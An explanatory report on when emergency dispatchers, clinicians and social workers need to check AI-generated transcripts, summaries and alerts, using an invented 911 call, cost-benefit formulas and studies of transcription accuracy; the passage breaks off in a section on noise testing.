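# Human Checking of AI-Generated Summaries, Transcripts and Alerts in High-Stakes Work

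## What operators receive from AI tools and what can be wrong with it

Emergency dispatchers, nurses, social workers and many others now act on text written by software. A speech-recognition program transcribes a phone call, a language model summarises the transcript in a few lines, and another program scans the words and displays an alert. Any of these outputs can be wrong. The operator, the person who must act on the information, can check an output by comparing it with its source (the call, recording, record or interview from which it was produced) or by asking whoever supplied the information. Checks take time, and operators often have only seconds or minutes. The practical problem is knowing when an operator can act on an output without checking it, and what evidence would justify an organisation in allowing that.

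The emergency call centre is the clearest case, because operators there receive several kinds of output at once and have the least time. Much the same sequence occurs in clinics, where a recorded consultation becomes a transcript and then a draft note, and in social work, where an interview becomes a transcript and then an assessment.

### What the tools do and how many centres have them

In the United States, the people who answer 911 calls and send out crews are called telecommunicators. In March 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described what AI tools were doing for them. Live transcription puts the caller's words on the screen, and two-way language services transcribe and translate both speech and text messages. Other software looks for keywords in the live transcript and raises a written alert, which some systems also send straight to police monitoring rooms.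 Metro Nashville had used real-time transcription since June 2024, and in Hamilton County, Tennessee, keyword alerts prompted supervisors to listen in on critical calls. Some tools deal with callers directly, such as an assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, that was handling up to 40% of calls on the administrative lines.

*Survey* (Carey, 2026), published on the trade site EMS1 in December 2026, reported that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed thought that AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff. The 42% combines centres that use a tool on live calls with centres that are still evaluating one. A day later, *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (SecurityInfoWatch,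 2026) reported the higher figure from research by APCO International, a professional association, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to the centres. Both reports list the same three uses first, so the two figures may well come from one survey. Either way, the share of centres where someone acts on an AI output during a live emergency must be smaller than either figure.

Outsiders do not always know which emergency call centres use AI. According to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026), Seattle's fire department had used AI to analyse medical calls for more than two years without telling the public.

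Staff shortages are one reason for the interest in AI tools. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* cites a survey of 1,379 people in emergency centres, in which 74% reported open positions and 58% reported difficulty hiring. A centre that buys a tool because it is short of staff also has few people to compare the tool's output with recordings.

The official descriptions contain very little information about accuracy. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a set of case studies from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, states that AI can accurately transcribe addresses and names but gives no test results. CISA credits translation tools in New Orleans with processing calls 70% faster by removing the need for an outside translator, but does not explain how this was measured. However, Karl Fasold,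 the director of the New Orleans centre, told NTIA that his staff still relied on translation services and used the AI for the first critical part of a call, while they waited for the interpreter to join. Practice may have changed between the two documents, but the basis for the 70% comparison is unclear.

In April 2024, an AI system in Monterey County, California, received 9,635 calls and resolved 2,920 of them, about 30%, without a call-taker. NTIA later listed an average reduction of 36% in the county's non-emergency calls under the heading of proven impact. These figures measure workload and do not show how many of the 2,920 callers, if any, had an emergency that the system failed to recognise.

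Vendors' accuracy claims are a reason to test a tool, but they deserve little credit on their own because vendors have something to sell. Evidence of accuracy comes from an independent tester who runs the tool on calls like the centre's own and counts the mistakes.

### One call through the chain

In an invented example, a woman rings 911 at two in the morning from a house on Elm Street. She speaks Spanish, and a fan is roaring in the background. Her husband, 58, has collapsed in the bathroom. He does not answer her and is making noises like snoring. She gives the house number as *setenta y dos*, seventy-two. Near the end she adds that her daughter has had a headache and has been vomiting since they lit the heater that evening. Two people ill in a closed house with a heater running should make a dispatcher think of carbon monoxide, an odourless gas that a faulty heater can give off. A dispatcher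 who thought of it would tell the family to get out and would warn the crew before they went in.

The speech-recognition program makes one mistake, writing *sesenta y dos*, sixty-two, which differs from the right number by a single consonant. The translation program translates the Spanish text correctly. The summariser copies the address, leaves out the daughter and the heater, and adds that the caller is giving CPR, which nobody on the call has mentioned. The alert program matches the collapse and the snoring noises to its pattern for cardiac arrest. Its rule for dangerous gases looks for the words "gas" and "carbon monoxide", and the caller used neither.

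| Stage | House number | Daughter and heater | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's words | 72 | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Transcript | 62 | Present | Absent |
| Translation | 62 | Present | Absent |
| Summary | 62 | Missing | "Caller is giving CPR" |
| Alert | "Possible cardiac arrest, 62 Elm Street" | No gas alert | Absent |

The same wrong address now appears in four outputs. An operator who sees it in both the summary and the alert may well take the agreement for confirmation, although both repeat a single mishearing. The later programs added no errors to the address, and the translation accurately rendered a faulty text. The number does not look odd, because 62 Elm Street is a valid address, and a phone's location estimate may be too coarse to tell one house from its neighbour.

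A better model further down the chain can sometimes repair the error if the text holds a clue that conflicts with it, such as a remark that the house stands on a corner. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" among the things with which leading general-purpose systems struggled, though it was describing AI systems in general, not call-handling software specifically. The invented call has a more basic problem, because the transcript does not preserve the sound that distinguished seventy from sixty, and a program that works only from the text cannot recover it.

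Much therefore depends on the first link, where the audio is often poor. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) describes a transcription tool for the radio traffic that Watch Duty, a nonprofit wildfire-alert service, follows. On degraded radio audio, the tool cut the word error rate (the words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken) from 38% to 22.34%. This is the developer's own figure, and even if it is accurate, it leaves more than one error for every five words. Watch Duty's staff and volunteers verify a fire before they send out an alert. A low error rate doesn't guarantee safety either. If the woman on Elm Street spoke 120 words, the single error that sends the ambulance to the wrong house gives her transcript an error rate below 1%.

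In *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave of public safety*, an article for police and dispatch managers, Cottrell and Hsiung warn that an undertrained telecommunicator working with automated transcription may feed bad data into systems the whole agency has begun to rely on. They follow the data as far as the patrol car. The officer or paramedic who receives it usually has no access to the call.

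### Fabrication, omission and distortion

The summary of the Elm Street call contains one example of each of the three ways in which a text can go wrong.

A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement in the output that the source does not support. The line about CPR is one, and it could do harm because a dispatcher who believes chest compressions are under way may skip the instructions for starting them.

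A distortion is a fact from the source that has been changed, such as a wrong severity, speaker, time or negation. The house number "62" is an example. Strictly speaking, the source does not support it either, so the definition overlaps with that of fabrication, and anyone counting errors needs a rule to separate the two. A workable rule is to count an error as a distortion if it has a counterpart in the source. The house number is then a distortion because the caller did give one, while the mention of CPR is a fabrication because she said nothing about it.

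Distortions of negation are especially serious because losing one word reverses the meaning. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a case that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One, Axon's tool for drafting police reports, wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the body-camera footage, the woman said that there had been no threats. The police caught the error because they were testing the tool on a past case and could compare the draft with the footage. An officer with only the draft would have had little reason to doubt it.

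An omission is a fact in the source that the operator needs and the output leaves out. The definition includes need because a useful summary has to leave some facts out. The summary can leave out the fan in the background, but it should include the daughter and the heater because they change what the crew should do on arrival. Need also depends on the reader, so a summary that leaves out the husband's medicines is defective for a paramedic but may be complete for a police officer going to the same house.

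Omissions are the hardest of these errors to see in the output itself because, unlike fabrications and distortions, they leave no words for a reader to question. The Elm Street summary reads as a complete account of a man's collapse, and its brevity raises no suspicion because summaries are supposed to be brief. Even a careful reviewer can miss the omission by checking only whether each statement in the summary appears in the recording. A reviewer who does this will find the invented CPR and the wrong number, but won't notice that the summary leaves out the daughter. To notice that, the reviewer has to start with the recording and check whether each important fact is in the summary.

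### What an alert can get wrong

An alert is simpler than a summary. The tool either flags a call as a particular kind of case, such as a cardiac arrest, or does not. It can therefore be wrong by flagging a call that is not such a case or by missing one that is. Three measures describe how often these errors occur.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the alert flags. If the gas alert flags half of the calls in which there is dangerous gas in the house, its sensitivity is 50%. Specificity is the share of non-cases, which make up most calls, that the alert does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are for real cases.

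People easily confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags, while positive predictive value is the share of flags that are real cases. When a condition is rare, even a tool with high sensitivity and high specificity may have a low positive predictive value, meaning that most of its alarms are false, because there are so many ordinary calls it can flag by mistake.

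Operators get a sense of a tool's predictive value by working with it, since they see its alerts and often learn how the calls ended. They don't get a similar sense of its sensitivity, because a missed case looks the same on screen as a call with nothing wrong, and someone has to look for it afterwards. A single "accuracy" figure doesn't show either measure. Researchers in Copenhagen ran a randomised trial of a live alert for cardiac arrest, which accounts for a small share of emergency calls. A program that never raised an alert would be right about nearly all emergency calls while missing every cardiac arrest.

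### Automation bias

Errors in an output do harm only if someone acts on them, and people tend to do so. Automation bias is the habit of following an automated output, or taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, instead of seeking and weighing other information.

One form of the bias is acting on a wrong output, which psychologists call an error of commission. Suppose that the dispatcher on the Elm Street call knows some Spanish and half heard *setenta* (seventy), but the screen shows 62, and the dispatcher sends the ambulance there. The other form, an error of omission, is missing what the tool did not flag. No gas alert appears, so the dispatcher does not ask whether anyone else in the house feels ill, as they might have done without a tool that watches for gas. An error of omission in this sense is a person's failure to do something, not a fact missing from a summary.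 Experimenters have produced both forms of the bias in simulated work.

An operator who follows a bad output shows automation bias only if they relied on it instead of other information that was at hand or easy to get. A dispatcher who acted on a wrong address was misled rather than biased if they spoke no Spanish, had no other indication of the address and had no time to ask for it again. Training or a better screen may help a biased operator, but a misled one needs a more accurate tool or a way to check the source.

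### No check, a targeted check and a full check

If the operator in the Elm Street case acts on the output without checking it, the ambulance goes to the wrong house, and no one gives CPR instructions or warns about the air inside.

A targeted check compares only chosen items. The natural choices are critical items, meaning details that could change the action taken if they were wrong, such as an address, a dose, an allergy or a weapon. The dispatcher might ask the woman to repeat the house number one digit at a time. *Siete* and *seis* are much harder to confuse than *setenta* and *sesenta*, and the question takes a few seconds. If the dispatcher also asks what she is doing for her husband, her answer will show that the CPR was invented. But a targeted check covers only the items on its list, so the dispatcher will learn about the daughter only if the list includes a question about other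 people in the house.

A full check compares the whole output with the source. Done properly, it can find all three errors, but it takes at least as long as the recording, and no dispatcher has that much time while a man lies unconscious. The checker must also understand the source, which in this case is in Spanish. Comparing the summary with the transcript is faster, since the transcript is quick to read and on the same screen, but it would find only the errors about the daughter and the CPR. It would miss the wrong address because the transcript is also AI-generated and contains the same mistake.

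Operators can check AI output in stages, or after they first act on it. In the arrangement Fasold described in New Orleans, AI translates the start of the call and a human interpreter joins afterwards. The dispatcher can send a crew based on the AI translation, then confirm the address through the interpreter while the crew is on its way.

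## Deciding which outputs need a check before anyone acts

Whether an output needs a check, and whether the check has to come before the action, depends on how much harm an error would do and how many resources the check takes. Some errors can be corrected after someone acts, as when a dispatcher redirects a crew sent to the wrong address, but a nurse cannot take back an injection. An organisation can compare the likely harm with the resources needed before it switches a tool on, using rough estimates at first and measured values later.

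### Weighing the check against the harm

The comparison uses four quantities. The error rate, p, is the share of outputs with an error serious enough to change the action. The detection rate, d, is the share of those errors that the check catches in time. H is the harm from acting on such an error, and c is the burden of one check, including any harm from the delay.

Without a check, errors cost p × H per output on average. With a check, the errors that slip through still cost p × (1 − d) × H, and the organisation pays c every time, including the many times when the output was right. Subtracting one from the other shows that a check pays when

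p × d × H > c.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives an equivalent rule for readers who can ignore, verify or trust a scientific paper. In the basic model, readers who verify a paper find every error, so d is 100% and drops out. A footnote allows for readers who miss some errors, which leads to the inequality above.

Suppose that a wrong address delays an ambulance by 600 seconds and that reading the address back to the caller takes 5 seconds. These figures are invented to illustrate how the result depends on both times.

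| Error rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | Average delay prevented | Net effect of a 5-second read-back | Average delay left from missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 4.8 seconds | 0.2 seconds lost | 1.2 seconds |
| 2% | 80% | 9.6 seconds | 4.6 seconds gained | 2.4 seconds |
| 2% | 40% | 4.8 seconds | 0.2 seconds lost | 7.2 seconds |

At an error rate of 1%, the benefits of the read-back roughly equal its drawbacks, and at 2% they clearly outweigh them. If callers say "yes" without listening and the detection rate drops to 40%, the read-back is no longer worth doing, even though the tool's error rate hasn't changed. To decide whether the check is worth doing, a centre therefore needs both the tool's error rate, p, and the detection rate, d, which it can measure only by testing the people who check.

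The last row also shows that an output can be unsafe even when a check isn't worth doing. If the check isn't worth doing because errors are rare and mild, the operator can reasonably do without it. But a check can also fail the comparison because it catches too few errors, which leaves most of the original risk in place. The centre in the last row needs a better check, such as asking the caller to say the number digit by digit.

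The term c may be smaller than the time the check takes. For *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* (2016), Ellensen, Wisborg and colleagues listened to 299 recorded calls from August 2011 at seven Norwegian emergency medical centres. Operators confirmed the location within a minute in 83% of the calls. The median time to dispatch for those calls was 2 minutes 23 seconds, against 3 minutes when confirmation took between one and two minutes. The difference was not statistically significant, but early confirmation did not go with slower dispatch. However, the study counted locations that callers volunteered as well as those that operators asked for, so it cannot isolate the effect of a read-back.

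H can also be smaller than it looks. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, point out that catching an error helps only if the worker can then correct it. In their model, the value of catching an error is the difference between success and failure, multiplied by the chance that the worker succeeds on a second attempt, minus the labour of redoing the task. A caller can repeat a house number in seconds, but a social worker who finds the summary of a two-hour interview unreliable may have to go back to the recording and write a new summary.

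### Where the arithmetic misleads

If 120 callers each wait five seconds longer, the total delay is the same as if one caller waits ten minutes longer. The effects on survival differ, because five seconds will rarely decide whether a patient lives, while ten minutes often will if the heart has stopped. A read-back that only breaks even in seconds is therefore probably well worth having. It would be better to express both H and c as a chance of death or serious injury, even if the estimates are rough.

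Rare catastrophic errors are harder to assess than common ones. Any decent test will show that a tool gets one address in a hundred wrong. But a tool might omit the mention of a gun, and so get an officer killed, only once in 100,000 calls. That harm is large enough to dominate the average, yet a trial of a few thousand calls will probably contain no such case. The probability therefore remains unknown, and multiplying it by the size of the harm gives little guidance.

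For errors of this kind, an organisation can set a minimum detection rate instead of minimising average cost. Gan and Gan (2026) show in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the two aims can conflict. In their model, staff work alongside an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. Requiring the staff to catch at least half of all errors during a breakdown cost nothing extra when the checker was mediocre, because the organisation would have kept them in practice anyway. With a very good checker, the same requirement added about 15% to costs. These figures come from an illustrative example, not a real workplace, but they show that meeting a minimum detection rate may cost more than an organisation would spend if it only minimised average cost.

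The error rate also differs between callers. Suppose that 90% of a centre's calls are in English, with an address error rate of 0.5%, and the other 10% go through translation, with a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%, at which reading back every address takes slightly more time than it saves. But the read-back prevents an average of 26.4 seconds of delay on each translated call, compared with 2.4 seconds on each English one. Over 1,000 calls, reading back every address loses 200 seconds overall, while reading back only the translated ones saves 2,140. A centre that looked only at the overall rate would drop the check even for translated calls, where it saves time. The same can happen with strong accents, children's voices and bad lines.

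Errors also come in clusters. A software update may garble one street name in every call until somebody notices, or a storm may bring a hundred callers on poor connections in an hour. An error rate of 1% over a year can mean months with almost no errors and one weekend with many. Sending several crews to wrong addresses at once does more harm than sending the same number over a year, because the centre then has no spare ambulance.

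Finally, p and d are not independent. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI model rarely errs, and so miss the few errors that remain. In the address example, suppose a better tool cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, but the operators relax and their detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. Errors fall by three quarters, but the average delay from missed errors falls by only a quarter, from 2.4 seconds to 1.8.

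### Who should decide

If the organisation doesn't make this comparison, its operators will. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes nurses who were short of time and consciously skipped a required second check when the risk seemed low or they felt sure of their own and their colleagues' accuracy. These nurses were making the same comparison in their heads. Such judgements may often be right, but there are two reasons not to leave the decision to operators.

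The worker and the institution may weigh effort and success differently. Huang and colleagues model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI tool and check the result, or give it to the tool and not check. In their illustrative settings, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. A worker who finds checking slow may therefore rationally stop doing it, to the institution's loss, even without laziness or automation bias. This change can be abrupt, since a slight difference in the tool's quality or the worker's skill at finding errors can move the worker from checking to not checking at all.

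The other is that people may judge error rates badly. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and failed at one, three or five of them. The participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Someone who expected the failure rate to continue, and cared only about the money, would have bid about $0.45 after seeing one failure and $0.25 after seeing five. The average bids were $0.27 and $0.21. People did trust the worse tool less, but their average bids differed by only 6 cents, when the expected reward differed by 20. Participants had to write the instructions to the tool themselves, which may explain some of their caution, and ordinary internet users drawing diagrams are very different from nurses. Still, the result gives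 little reason to think that operators who rely on their own impressions will adjust enough when a tool gets worse.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automated work gets cheaper and human checking does not, cost pressure pushes organisations to use outputs without checking them. A centre that bought a tool because it was short of staff will feel this pressure, which is a reason to write down p, d, H and c where others can dispute them.

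### Five ways to handle an output

An operator can act on an output without checking it, check only its critical items, check it while acting on it, check all of it, or work without it because the organisation has withheld it.

People can act on an output without checking it first if an error would do little harm. In 2025, according to CISA, supervisors in North Central Texas were testing a program that flags telecommunicators who have handled several tragic calls or spent a long time on a stressful one. If a supervisor responds by asking how the person is, a false flag leads only to a short conversation. The same flag would need a check if the centre used it to take people off shift.

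Checking only critical items uses the available time where errors would do the most damage. The operator, or preferably the person who designs the screen, can rank items by how much harm a check prevents per second. An address will usually rank first. Passing this check is evidence that the listed items are correct, but it provides very little evidence about the rest of the output.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a spot check that finds no errors should raise a reviewer's confidence in a text. They assume that half of all AI-written texts are entirely correct and the other half contain two false claims each. A reviewer picks five claims at random, checks them perfectly and finds nothing wrong. If the text has 10 claims, the chance that it is entirely correct rises from 50% to 82%. If it has 80 claims, the chance rises only to 53%, because five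 random picks will usually miss both false claims. To be 80% sure that the text is entirely correct, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. When they simulated the checks on texts built from claims in two fact-checking datasets, the results matched their formula.

Checking a list of critical items should prevent more harm than checking a random sample, because someone chose the items for their consequences. Even so, an operator who has confirmed the address in a long summary may feel that they have checked the whole text. Shorter summaries reduce this problem, provided that they don't leave out facts the operator needs. Checking a random sample or a list drawn from the summary won't reveal omissions.

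An operator who can reverse an action can check the output while acting on it, which can considerably change the balance between the delay a check prevents and the delay it adds. With the earlier tool, which has a 1% error rate, and a read-back that catches 80% of errors, reading the address back before sending the ambulance prevents 4.8 seconds of delay on average and adds 5. If the dispatcher sends the ambulance first and reads the address back at once, a crew with the wrong address might lose 60 seconds before it turns round, instead of 600. The read-back then prevents 4.3 seconds of delay on average without delaying any ambulance. It still takes five seconds of the dispatcher's attention, which matters if another call is waiting or the caller needs CPR instructions.

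A full check makes sense when the action is hard to reverse, the whole text matters and nobody is in danger while the reviewer works. Most records used as evidence, or as the basis for a decision about someone's liberty or family, meet these conditions.

Withholding an output is the right choice when errors are too common or too harmful and no practical check would catch enough of them. Kuhle gives a threshold for cases where checking takes more resources than it is worth. V is the benefit of acting on a correct output and H is the harm of acting on a wrong one, both measured against working without the output. A person should use the output only if the chance that it is correct is at least H ÷ (V + H); below that, working without it is better. If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct output does good, the output has to be right at least 90% of the time. Bańka and Chudziak derive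 the same threshold for a text that has passed a partial check.

Software can help sort outputs between these choices. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a system in which an initial check scores each answer, and the score determines whether the system accepts the answer, rejects it or sends it to a more reliable but more expensive check. The aim is to use the second check rarely while limiting both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. A dispatch centre could compare the address in the transcript with the phone's location estimate and ask for a read-back when the two are far apart. That would catch a wrong town but not the error on Elm Street, where the houses were too close together. Asking another language model to approve a summary is a weaker check than it sounds, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Kuhle cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who evaluated more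 than 350 language models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

The table below applies the five choices to ten outputs. The assignments are judgements, and a centre with its own measurements may have good reason to change an assignment. A legal duty to review an output overrides any assignment in the table.

| AI output | Choice | Reason |
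|---|---|---|
| Searchable transcript of a routine administrative call | Act unchecked | An error costs a clerk a second search, and the recording still exists |
| Flag that a telecommunicator has had several distressing calls | Act unchecked | The supervisor only asks how the person is |
| Call summary for a crew on its way | Check critical items | The address, weapons, hazards and allergies can change what the crew does |
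| Draft note of a routine clinic visit | Check critical items | The clinician has just heard the conversation, but a wrong dose or allergy may harm the patient later |
| Address in a suspected cardiac arrest | Act and check in parallel | Seconds matter, and the crew can turn round |
| Alert for a possible cardiac arrest | Act and check in parallel | The dispatcher can send a crew, ask about breathing and cancel if the alert was false |
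| Draft police report | Check fully | One lost "no" can reverse the meaning, and the officer usually has time to watch the footage |
| Draft assessment for a decision to remove a child | Check fully | An omission may matter as much as a false statement, and the decision is hard to undo |
| Translated dosing instructions that nobody on duty can read | Withhold until a qualified translator has seen them | An error could poison the patient, and no one present could find it |
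| Message that a call contains "no hazards" | Withhold | Operators may stop asking about hazards, and a missed one leaves nothing on screen to question |

### Should people check everything?

Many would reject this sorting and require a person to check every output. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026), which goes on to criticise the idea.

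There are serious reasons to check everything. Selective checking requires an organisation to know in advance which outputs are risky, and it is often wrong. An output that looks routine may leave out the heater. Checking also keeps people in practice. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation with the best automated checker detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed, because the staff no longer practised. The organisation with the weakest checker detected 86.8% and 75.0%, respectively. By analogy, a centre that stops checking a class of outputs because the tool is so reliable may have nobody who can check them when the tool deteriorates.

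*Medical error in neonatal units* (Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 Italian units about how they handle medicines, also seems at first to support universal checks. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year as units where one checked every drug, though the confidence interval was wide (2.1 to 18.6).

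But units that did no second check had no clearly higher odds of being in the high-error group than units that checked everything, which would be strange if checking fewer drugs caused more errors. Reporting habits are a likelier explanation. Units with an electronic error-reporting system also had nearly five times the odds of being in that group, and such systems presumably record errors rather than cause them. Massenzi and colleagues suggest in their discussion that checking only high-alert drugs was more effective at detecting errors. The survey can't settle the matter because it counted the errors that units reported, not the errors they made.

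Long experience with nurses' double-checks, in which two nurses verify a medicine before one of them gives it, is evidence against requiring a check on every output. These checks don't involve AI, but they show how a check that everyone must do all the time can be missed or done poorly. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses double-checked between about half and nearly all of the doses that required it, depending on the setting. A second nurse was often unavailable or busy, and some checks were superficial or not independent. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

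Even when nurses do the check, the benefit may be small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, or about one fewer error for every 1,160 medicines. If the second check takes a minute, preventing one error takes about 19 hours of nursing time. That is worthwhile to prevent a tenfold overdose of a chemotherapy drug, but not to prevent a vitamin tablet from being given an hour late. Better evidence might change the estimate, since Zhao and colleagues found the research on whether double-checking reduces errors insufficient and mixed. They advise hospitals to direct the requirement at higher-risk situations and provide the staff to meet it. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which Massenzi and colleagues quote,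 also recommends "the selective and proper use of independent double-checks" so that the check does not become a ritual.

Toro-Tobon objects that clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and that requiring them to approve every output makes them ultimately responsible for a system they did not build and often cannot inspect. Two years earlier, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) similarly argued in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that human watchfulness is too unreliable to depend on so heavily. A universal check that people perform badly may even be worse than openly leaving outputs unchecked, because managers will rely on it.

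Delay is a weaker argument against checking than it first appears, because a pause to get the facts right can speed up help across a whole service even though it delays the individual call. From October 2015, some English ambulance services tried such a pause, though without any AI. Call-takers asked a few questions at the start to identify the most urgent cases and sent an ambulance to those at once. For all other calls, they had up to 240 seconds to assess the case first. *Ambulance Response Programme* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) compared the pilot services with others that had not changed. The pilots sent fewer ambulances that they then had to cancel, and they reached the most urgent patients sooner because more crews were free. The services identified no serious incidents associated with the change, although incident reports can miss harm.

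In the same trial, the pause couldn't apply to everyone. The most urgent calls had to skip it, but the opening questions identified only about 75% of them in most services, so some patients in immediate danger waited for the fuller assessment. A rule for selective checking will misclassify some calls in the same way. The organisation can find out how many only by comparing a random sample of the unchecked outputs with their sources afterwards.

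## Testing transcripts and translations

To weigh the harm from errors against the work of checking, an organisation needs to know its own tool's error rate on its own material. It makes sense to test transcripts and translations first, because summaries and alerts are usually based on them and contain the same errors. The tester compares each output with a reference transcript or translation, which people have made carefully from the recording.

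### Word error rate

Developers usually describe the accuracy of a speech-recognition program by its word error rate. The tester lines up the program's transcript with the reference and counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a spoken word that is missing) and insertions (a word that nobody spoke). Then

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken.

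Suppose a caller says, in 25 words: "Um, please hurry, my husband has collapsed and he is breathing funny. We are at fifteen Mill Lane, the blue house by the old church." Program A makes one error, writing "fifty" for "fifteen". Program B leaves out "um" and "please", writes "an" for "and" and "a blue house" for "the blue house", and adds "so" before "we".

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
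| Substitutions | 1 | 2 |
| Deletions | 0 | 2 |
| Insertions | 0 | 1 |
| Word error rate | 1 ÷ 25 = 4% | 5 ÷ 25 = 20% |
| Address | 50 Mill Lane (wrong) | 15 Mill Lane (right) |

A buyer who compared only the rates would choose Program A, even though the error in its transcript would send the ambulance to the wrong house. One call is too few to judge either program, but even over thousands of calls, the program with the better rate can get more house numbers wrong, because house numbers are a tiny share of the words people say.

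A substitution may distort a fact, a deletion may omit one and an insertion may fabricate one. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested nine dictation setups and found that those with similar overall error rates made different kinds of errors. It recommends reporting wrong, missing and extra words separately.

Word error rate also doesn't measure whether the transcript identifies the right speaker. If a dispatcher asks "Does he have a gun?" and the transcript attributes the question to the caller, the rate is still zero because every word is right. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* therefore counts wrong-speaker errors separately, along with errors that change the intended meaning.

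*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well word error rate tracks clinical harm. The study used 298 patient utterances that commercial programs had transcribed imperfectly, taken from 21 telehealth calls and 21 mock consultations. Two clinicians compared each transcript with the correct text and rated whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition: 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact and 2 for a change with significant impact. Word error rate separated harmless errors from serious ones only weakly, partly because negation can change a single word and reverse the meaning, as when "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't some extra bleeding". Automatic scores that compare the meaning of the two texts did better, but none was reliable.

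The clinicians agreed on 79% of the ratings, and most of their disagreements were about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. They then met and settled their differences. Ellis and colleagues also tuned a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to do the same rating task. On 50 test cases, it matched the settled ratings 90% of the time, compared with 94% and 80% for the two clinicians' original ratings.

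A model that rates errors this well would let an organisation score far more transcripts than its staff could. But with only 50 cases, the true figure could be anywhere between about 82% and 96%, and the same model had drafted the reference transcripts for the telehealth calls before people corrected them. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs the telehealth service. For now, it is safer to use such a model to pick out transcripts for a person to review.

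### Scoring critical items

A tester can estimate p, the error rate that matters, more closely by scoring critical items directly. Before looking at any output, someone listens to the recording and lists these items, such as the address, the callback number and any weapon. The tester then compares the output with the list and marks each item as right, wrong, missing or invented.

*SeaAlert* (2026) uses this approach for distress calls from ships. Its software extracts the vessel's name, call sign, position, number of people on board and type of emergency from noisy radio transcripts, and the researchers compare each field with the known details. If the software crashes or returns an unusable answer, they count the fields as failures. A dispatch centre should also count crashes and unusable answers as failures, because an operator who receives no transcript doesn't get the address either.

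Tests should score addresses separately rather than infer address accuracy from an overall word error rate. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, found that speech models with low error rates on standard benchmarks often fail on short, important utterances such as US street names. Together AI's *How speech models fail* reports that 15 models, tested on 2,262 utterances by 78 speakers, got the street name wrong 39% of the time on average. A dispatch system would often do better, since it can compare the transcript with a list of local streets and the phone's location.

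Test results also depend on the scoring rule. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tests whether programs can recover exact details such as postal addresses, phone numbers and case numbers. According to Vals AI, which publishes the results, a recording passes only if every target item in it is correct. A program that transcribes each item correctly 95% of the time would get every item right in only about 77% of calls with five items, assuming that the errors are independent. The benchmark also reports the share of items that software could recover from an imperfect transcript, which would suit a centre that does not want to count "Elm St" or "sixty-two" as errors.

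Some testers score a whole vocabulary instead of a short list. Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, calculated a medical word error rate that counted only errors in the names of diagnoses, procedures and drugs. This measure suits software that fills in a medical form, but it excludes "no pulse" and "short of breath", which a dispatcher needs more than the name of a procedure. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* adds a count of how often a program gets each clinical term wrong. A program with an excellent average may still get one drug name wrong every time, which could endanger patients who take that drug.

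### Noise, accents, distress and poor lines

Averages also hide the calls on which a program does badly. To measure the effect of noise, Moser and colleagues generated 99 emergency dialogues in German with synthetic voices and added four kinds of background noise, each at five levels. They ran the 1,980 recordings through six programs, including several versions of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech-recognition model.

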